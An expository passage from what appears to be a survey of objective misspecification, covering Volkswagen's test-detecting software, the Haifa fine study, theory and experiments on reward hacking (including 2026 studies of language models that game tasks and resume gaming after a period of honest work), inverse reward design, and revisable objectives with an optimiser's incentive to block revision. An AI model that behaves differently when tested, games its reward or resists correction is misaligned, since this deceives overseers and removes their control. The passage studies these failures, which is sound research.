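The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the nitrogen oxides that cars may emit, and checks compliance with a standard test. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes about 590,000 Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesel vehicles, from model years 2009 to 2016, whose software detected when they were being tested and turned the emission controls fully on only then. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but in normal driving the 2.0-litre models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount,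 and the 3.0-litre models up to nine times.

The EPA issued its first notice of violation on 18 September 2015, and a week later announced it would start screening cars for such software. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties.

The case shows that a test can fail to limit harm if the system being tested can behave differently during the test. The statistical tests of finished policies described earlier have the same weakness, because they assume that the test resembles actual use. A policy that can tell the two apart could pass and still exceed the limit in use.

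The case doesn't show how likely a training process is to find such a strategy, because people designed Volkswagen's software and they could understand what the regulator wanted. But an artificial optimiser could find one without understanding or intending anything. If its objective rewards low emissions during tests and only performance the rest of the time, the highest-scoring policy may behave differently in the two situations.

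### A fine for lateness

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres fined parents 10 shekels (about $2.70 at the time) for each child collected at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The other four never had a fine.

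The table gives the average number of late collections per centre per week:

| Centres | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–8, fine | Weeks 5–16, fine | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and can't rule out either. Parents may have feared some unknown penalty for being late too often, then concluded from the fine that nothing worse than paying 10 shekels would happen. Or they may have felt they shouldn't exploit a teacher's generosity, until the fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy. At 10 shekels, that service was cheap compared with a babysitter, who cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

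Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine has this effect, and they expect a large enough one to reduce lateness. Later survey experiments that described a similar situation to respondents found that fines reduced lateness.

The parents weren't gaming a measurement, because the centres recorded their lateness correctly. Nor would an optimiser that exactly maximises a written objective react as they did. Suppose it chooses *x* when the coefficient is λ, and *y* when the coefficient is a larger number λ′. Each choice is the best for its own coefficient:

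*G*(*x*) − λ · *M*(*x*) ≥ *G*(*y*) − λ · *M*(*y*)

*G*(*y*) − λ′ · *M*(*y*) ≥ *G*(*x*) − λ′ · *M*(*x*)

Adding the two lines and rearranging gives:

(λ′ − λ) · (*M*(*x*) − *M*(*y*)) ≥ 0

The reading for *y* therefore can't be higher than the reading for *x*. A larger coefficient can increase the actual harm, as it did when the owner built the pipe, but it can't increase the recorded harm. In Haifa the recorded harm rose, so the fine must have changed something besides the price, such as the parents' guilt or their fear of a worse penalty. An optimiser whose objective contains only the written terms has no guilt for a fine to remove. The study is more relevant when the optimiser is a person, such as a factory owner who might treat a small charge as permission to pollute.

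### Proxies that nobody can game

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* which proxies are safe however an optimiser improves its score. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy score while lowering the true reward. If no switch can do this, the pair is "unhackable".

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because the omitted kitchen is never worth more than a room the proxy counts.

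This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another cleans the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time. Their proxy values are 1 and 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9, so the same proxy is now hackable.

The main theorem extends this to every environment with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the state and the action. If the agent can use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. As in the earlier proof about constrained agents, a policy's value under each reward is a weighted sum of the time it spends on each action in each state. Unless one of these conditions holds, some small change to a policy raises one sum and lowers the other. The result still holds if we consider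 only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because they leave room for small changes in every direction. But if the agent has only a finite list of policies that differ in how they spend their time, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

If the factory's meter always records half the damage, doubling λ corrects for the error, but no value of λ can correct for a meter that misses only the waste discharged at night.

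The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training would find it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts a dishwashing robot as misdirected because the robot could have solved climate change instead. Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as misdirected only if it does worse than a reference policy. Skalse and colleagues recommend validating a policy trained on a learned reward before using it, though Volkswagen's cars show that the validation must also cover ordinary use.

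### Trained agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports an early systematic test, using nine faulty proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. With five of the proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of these cases the fall was abrupt. In the traffic simulation, for example, only the larger networks blocked the slip road, as in the tests of reference penalties described earlier.

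One of the traffic proxies measured speed only near the junction. Pan and colleagues compare this kind of fault to a city that monitors congestion only on its motorways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. As with the factory's pipe, the cost moves to where it isn't measured, but here nobody has to build anything to move it.

The correlation between proxy and true reward would have given little warning, because it was positive in most settings, including some where the true reward fell. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Each of their three detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. They add that a detector used in training must withstand a policy optimising against it, because the detector becomes another measurement to game.

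These were small agents in which the researchers had planted faults. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested recent language models on tasks that use software tools, and found substantially more reward hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had been trained with reinforcement learning, than in its sibling DeepSeek-V3. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), language models tried gaming and failed, switched to honest work, then returned to gaming in a form that succeeded. A developer who checked only during the honest period could have concluded that the problem had gone away.

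## Learning and revising the cost term

The failures in the last two sections came from objectives designers had fixed in advance. A designer can instead treat the cost term as a first attempt and correct it as evidence arrives about the harm or about what people want.

### Set a standard, then adjust the charge

*The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (Baumol and Oates, 1971) begins with a practical objection to Pigou's taxes. The right tax equals the damage done by one more unit of the activity, and nobody can put a money value on that for thousands of activities, especially when the damage is to health or scenery. The regulator also needs to know this damage at the best level of activity, not the current one. If a factory now does 50 cents of damage per unit but would do 20 cents after fitting smoke controls and making other worthwhile changes, the right tax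 is 20 cents, and a tax of 50 cents would cut production too far.

The regulator could try to reach the correct charge in stages by always setting it to the rate at which damage is currently rising. Baumol and Oates doubt that this process would always settle, and in the example of the factory on the river it doesn't. At 10 units, damage rises at a rate of 10 per unit, so the regulator charges 10 and the owner stops production. Damage then rises at a rate of zero, so the regulator removes the charge and the owner goes back to 10 units. The charge keeps alternating between 10 and zero and never reaches the correct value of 5.

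Their alternative is to choose a standard first, such as a maximum level of sulphur dioxide in a city's air. The regulator then charges every polluter the same amount per unit of emissions and raises the charge until the city meets the standard. This works like the multiplier updates described earlier, and the regulator only needs to measure the sulphur dioxide in the air.

The method also meets the standard at the lowest total cost. Suppose two factories each emit 10 tonnes and the city wants to halve the total. After the first factory has cut *a* tonnes, cutting a little more costs it *a* per tonne. The second factory is less adaptable, so after it has cut *b* tonnes, cutting a little more costs it 9*b* per tonne.

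| Method | First factory cuts | Second factory cuts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each must halve its emissions | 5 | 5 | 125 |
| Charge of 9 per tonne | 9 | 1 | 45 |

Each factory cuts pollution until cutting another tonne would cost more than the charge. The next tonne then costs both factories the same to cut, so moving part of the cut from one to the other can't save money. The regulator doesn't need to know either factory's costs. The owners don't need to maximise profit, as long as they produce their chosen output as cheaply as they can. Baumol and Oates cite one case in which uniform charges would have met a water quality target at about half the cost of direct controls.

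The proof assumes that each firm treats the charge as beyond its control. A firm large enough to influence the charge might cut its emissions only until the regulator stopped raising the charge.

### What the regulator still has to know

Baumol and Oates admit that the standard itself is somewhat arbitrary. They regard choosing it as a political decision, like choosing how much to spend on other public goods, and expect majority votes or elected representatives to get it only roughly right. The regulator can also revise the standard, for instance by tightening it if it turns out to be cheap to meet. But firms have to adapt their plants again after each revision, so they need warning.

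The regulator doesn't need a full estimate of the damage, but does need a rough idea of how it changes with output. Baumol and Oates recommend standards only where welfare falls steeply as the activity grows, over most of the relevant range, and where cutting back isn't very expensive. A standard suits the original factory because its net value is zero at 10 units and positive at every lower output above zero, so even a badly chosen standard is an improvement unless it closes the factory. On the river where three units of waste kill all the fish, 10 units is the best output, so any standard that reduces output makes things worse. Where the evidence of harm is clear, Baumol and Oates call it "a kind of perverse perfectionism" to reject a standard because it won't be optimal.

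The regulator also needs a sound measure of pollution. A common index of water pollution is the amount of oxygen that waste uses up as it decomposes. Inorganic poisons don't decompose, so they have little effect on the index. A charge based on this index could rise until the river met its standard, and polluters would still pay almost nothing for discharging these poisons.

### Reading the written objective as evidence

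A regulator revises a charge after seeing what firms do, but an artificial agent can treat its objective as uncertain from the start. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In one example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so she doesn't consider lava. When the robot later encounters lava, it may drive straight in if it takes her objective literally.

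Their central assumption is that a designer is likely to write a given objective to the extent that it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written objective | true reward) ∝ e^(β · *V*)

*V* is the average true reward the agent would earn in training by following the written objective, and β now stands for how good a designer the agent takes Alice to be. For each possible true reward, the agent multiplies this probability by its prior belief in that reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

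Suppose Alice could have written an objective that avoids grass or one that ignores it. On the training map, the first leads the robot along 8 squares of dirt, and the second along 6 squares, 4 of them grass. Each square costs 1, and the robot doesn't know whether Alice thinks a grass square costs 2 more.

| What Alice wants | True reward if she writes "avoid grass" | True reward if she writes "ignore grass" |
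|---|---|---|
| Grass costs nothing extra | −8 | −6 |
| Grass costs 2 extra | −8 | −14 |

With β = 1, Alice would write "avoid grass" 99.8% of the time if she minded grass and 12% of the time if she didn't. If the robot initially thought the two cases equally likely, it should be 89% sure that she minds now that she has written it.

Suppose the robot also began with a 10% belief that crossing lava costs 20. Neither training path touches lava, so every figure in the table is the same whether lava is costly or not. Alice's choice therefore gives the robot no evidence about lava, and its belief stays at 10%. It isn't justified in reading her objective literally and concluding that lava costs nothing because she gave it no penalty.

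The robot then has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose the new map has a route of 4 squares, one of them lava, and a detour of 10 squares of dirt:

| Route | If lava is harmless | If lava costs 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −4 | −24 | −6 |
| Around it | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that maximised the average of the reward functions it considers plausible would still cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across those functions, which is the detour.

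This rule needs a reference point because adding a constant to a reward function can change which function looks worst without changing which route scores highest under it. One of their solutions gives the starting position a value of zero under every candidate reward, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.

The tests of the method used small maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written objective literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. The task was much harder for both robots when the objective depended on a classifier that had learned to recognise only dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target.

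In another test, two sensors agreed throughout training, but lava looked like the target to one of them and like grass to the other. An objective based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training. The robot couldn't tell which objective Alice meant, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised.

### What caution costs

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They expect that asking the designer will work better than always assuming the worst. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), has the system select the set of objectives under consideration.

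The agent must also start by giving some probability to a reward close to the true one. If it had given none to rewards that penalise lava, it would have crossed. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to work out how it would have behaved under every objective Alice could have written. One shortcut is to work out only the behaviour that the objective she actually wrote produces in training, and treat it as β expert demonstrations. The more the agent trusts her as a designer, the larger β is.

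A more serious limit is that the method only protects against costs that were absent from the designer's situations, so it misses any that were present but unnoticed. If the training map had contained lava and Alice's objective had led straight across it, the robot would have inferred that she didn't mind crossing lava. Similarly, a factory owner who tests a production plan beside a village, unaware that the smoke harms anyone, would appear to have ignored the smoke on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is simple and suggest extending it to systematic mistakes.

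### Learning costs from what people have already arranged

The robot might learn about unlisted costs by observing the state of its environment. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have usually been acting in an environment before a robot arrives, so the environment's present state reflects what they want. If a vase stands intact in a busy room, people have probably been walking around it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the similar example of a spotless carpet beside a well-used path, and suggests treating the state as a choice people made among the states they could have left behind.

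Suppose an owner who doesn't care about the vase has a 20% chance of breaking it each day, while an owner who cares never breaks it. The robot initially considers the two equally likely. If the vase survives one day, the probability that its owner cares rises to 56%. After ten days, it rises to 90%, because an indifferent owner has only an 11% chance of going that long without breaking it. But if the owner's route never goes near the vase, it survives either way and the robot learns nothing from its survival.

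The algorithm of Shah and colleagues does this for whole sequences of actions. For each possible reward function, it adds up the probabilities of all the past actions that could have led to the present state, then looks for the reward function that makes this state most likely. It adds this inferred reward to the one the designer specified. They compared it with two impact penalties, one on any change to the observed features and one on relative reachability, in small simulated rooms:

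| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty on any change | Relative reachability | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't break the vase | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Don't break a moving toy train | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Harvest apples without being told to | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries without being told to | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Don't break a vase far from the owner's route | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

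The battery test shows the algorithm's advantage over an impact penalty. Using a battery is irreversible, so both penalties discouraged it. The algorithm inferred from the missing battery and the running train that the owner accepted using a battery to keep the train running. The penalties did better on the distant vase because they protect things whether or not anyone has shown that they care about them. When the robot didn't know where the owner had started, it also considered routes that passed the vase, and it avoided breaking the vase.

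The designer must still choose a coefficient to balance the inferred reward against the specified one, because the inferred reward usually favours keeping things as they are and the specified one usually requires a change. Shah and colleagues tuned this weight for every method, including the penalties. They also assumed that the robot knew how the environment worked and which features mattered. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) relaxed these assumptions in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* by training neural networks to simulate the past. They could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single state.

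For global costs, the main problem is that people didn't arrange everything they value. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there despite what people do, so their algorithm wouldn't infer that people want it. The state can also contain things that people dislike but couldn't prevent, such as a dirty river, which looks like evidence that nobody minds dirty rivers.

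### Learning limits from demonstrations

Demonstrations contain more information, because they show what people gave up. If every driver takes a ten-minute route when a six-minute one is available, the faster route may be unsafe. Given the rewards, a learning algorithm can search for constraints that would explain such choices. But demonstrations don't show whether a route nobody took was dangerous or just unnecessary. An algorithm that avoids everything undemonstrated will therefore be too cautious, while one that allows some undemonstrated actions may do harm.

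Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) address this trade-off in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. Their learner is given safe demonstrations and the task rewards, but not the constraints or the costs. It values each action in each state by combining the expected task reward with an assessment of how safe the state is. It can therefore favour highly rewarded behaviour, even when some steps are potentially unsafe, instead of only copying the most cautious reading of the demonstrations. They report good results against existing methods on difficult benchmark tasks. Because the learner can accept potentially unsafe steps, the method doesn't provide a limit that holds however large the reward.

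### Changing the objective as the optimiser works

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theorems on fixed objectives appeared earlier, also studied an optimiser whose objective a person can change at regular intervals. Each time, the person looks at the state of the world so far, then sends a new proxy objective, keeps the old one or switches the optimiser off.

Regular checks alone guarantee nothing, because between two checks the optimiser might destroy a huge amount of an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one. If the person has to prepare for the worst, their best option is to switch the optimiser off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it never moves to a state if another possible state scores at least as well, changes no attribute more, and changes at least one less. An efficient optimiser may still lower diversity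 to raise revenue, but it doesn't do so needlessly.

The person then has to choose which attributes to list. The choice depends on each attribute's sensitivity:

sensitivity = (utility from a little more of the attribute)/(resources that it uses)

In the content recommender, true utility is the sum of four attributes and resource use is the sum of their squares, so an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). In the plain feed, revenue and engagement are at 3, which gives each a sensitivity of 1/6, and diversity and well-being are at 6, which gives each a sensitivity of 1/12. Extra resources therefore add twice as much true utility when spent on revenue or engagement.

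Under Theorem 3, the person should list the attributes with the highest sensitivities. The proxy is then true utility calculated with the unlisted attributes held at their present levels. Within some distance of the present state, any efficient change that raises this proxy also raises true utility. The theorem assumes that utility is concave and resource use convex, as in the factory example, and that both are smooth. Every listed attribute must also be strictly more sensitive than every unlisted one.

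For the plain feed, the theorem supports listing revenue and engagement. The guarantee ends at the best outcome of 20, because all four attributes are equally sensitive there, so the person must switch the optimiser off at that point. If the person could list only one attribute, the theorem would give no guarantee even at the start, because revenue and engagement are equally sensitive then.

Proposition 4 extends the guarantee to a series of revisions, provided that the optimiser can't leave the safe neighbourhood between checks. The optimiser's top speed multiplied by the time between checks must therefore be small enough to keep it inside. If the recommender moved revenue and engagement from 3 to 7 before the next check, the total would have fallen to 16, less than the plain feed's 18.

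Even with frequent checks, Proposition 4 promises only improvement, not the best outcome. Proposition 5 does promise it, by combining revision with freezing. At each step, the person lists the most and the least sensitive attributes and the optimiser holds the rest steady. In the recommender, this takes four steps if each runs to completion:

| Listed attributes | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
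|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Revenue, well-being | 5.24 | 3 | 6 | 5.24 | 19.49 |
| Engagement, diversity | 5.24 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 19.97 |
| Revenue, engagement | 5 | 5 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 19.99 |
| Diversity, well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Each step moves resources from where they do least good to where they do most, until no such move is left.

These results don't require the person to write down their full utility function, but they do require the person to know how sensitive every attribute is at each check, even one as hard to measure as well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that efficiency, like freezing, is difficult to achieve in practice.

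They add that the optimiser must not hinder the person from changing its objective. Their model assumes that it won't, because the optimiser just receives each new proxy. But an optimiser that counts only revenue and engagement scores 10 if someone stops it at the best outcome and 14.1 if nobody does. If it can influence whether the revision happens, it scores higher by preventing the revision. Nayebi's proposal to rank deference above the task, described earlier, is one attempt to remove this incentive.

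### Behaviour doesn't reveal preferences by itself

All these methods of learning rely on some link between what people do and what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that observation can't supply that link. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Someone who always walks around a vase could be any of these:

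- a rational person who wants the vase intact
- a perfectly irrational person who wants it broken and always picks the worst way to achieve this
- a person with no preferences who walks that way regardless

All three behave identically in every situation, so watching for longer doesn't help tell them apart. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Without further assumptions, every policy has some possible reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could have.

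Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity in any reasonable programming language. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The third is close to the simplest possible. They also argue, without a proof, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than these, because it has to specify exactly how strong each human bias is. Asking people what they want doesn't resolve the ambiguity either, because their answers are also behaviour that has to be interpreted, and they vary with details as small as the order of the questions.

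They point out that people nonetheless judge each other's preferences, and often agree, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Designers can try to build these assumptions in, and the methods above already do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers are roughly competent, and Shah and colleagues assume that people choose whatever serves them best, apart from some random errors. Such assumptions rule out the perverse explanations, but a wrong assumption can produce a wrong cost. If someone keeps making the same mistake and the model allows only for random errors, the learned cost will treat the result as something they wanted.

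### Harm that comes too early or too late to correct

Revision works only if someone notices the harm while they can still repair it. The off signal in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model stops further changes but doesn't reverse earlier ones. A recommender can bring back diverse content under a new objective, but a regulator can't bring back dead fish by raising the charge. Starting with a high charge and lowering it slowly reduces this risk but also reduces output.

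Delay causes a different problem. If measurements of diversity and well-being lag behind, the person might think the recommender was at its best outcome of 20 when the true total had already fallen to 16. Lindner and colleagues add that designers usually revise a reward several times, but that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new situations. The impact penalties described earlier partly address both irreversible and delayed harm. Lindner and colleagues also describe an approach by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent asks an overseer which features of its environment it may change. This allows some corrections before the harm occurs, but the overseer has to foresee what the change will do.

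### Whose feedback counts

The people who bear a cost may not be the ones who give feedback, so an agent could learn perfectly what a factory owner wants and still ignore the costs to the village. Alice is the only source of evidence about the robot's true reward, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work.

Baumol and Oates would set the standard by collective choice, which gives the villagers a say if they can vote on it. Shah and colleagues suggest that if several people with different goals have shaped an environment, a learner could separate their individual tasks from the limits they all respect, and treat only the shared limits as costs. Both approaches depend on the affected people already having had some influence. If the villagers could neither vote on the smoke nor stop it, their preferences would not affect the standard or the state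 of the air.
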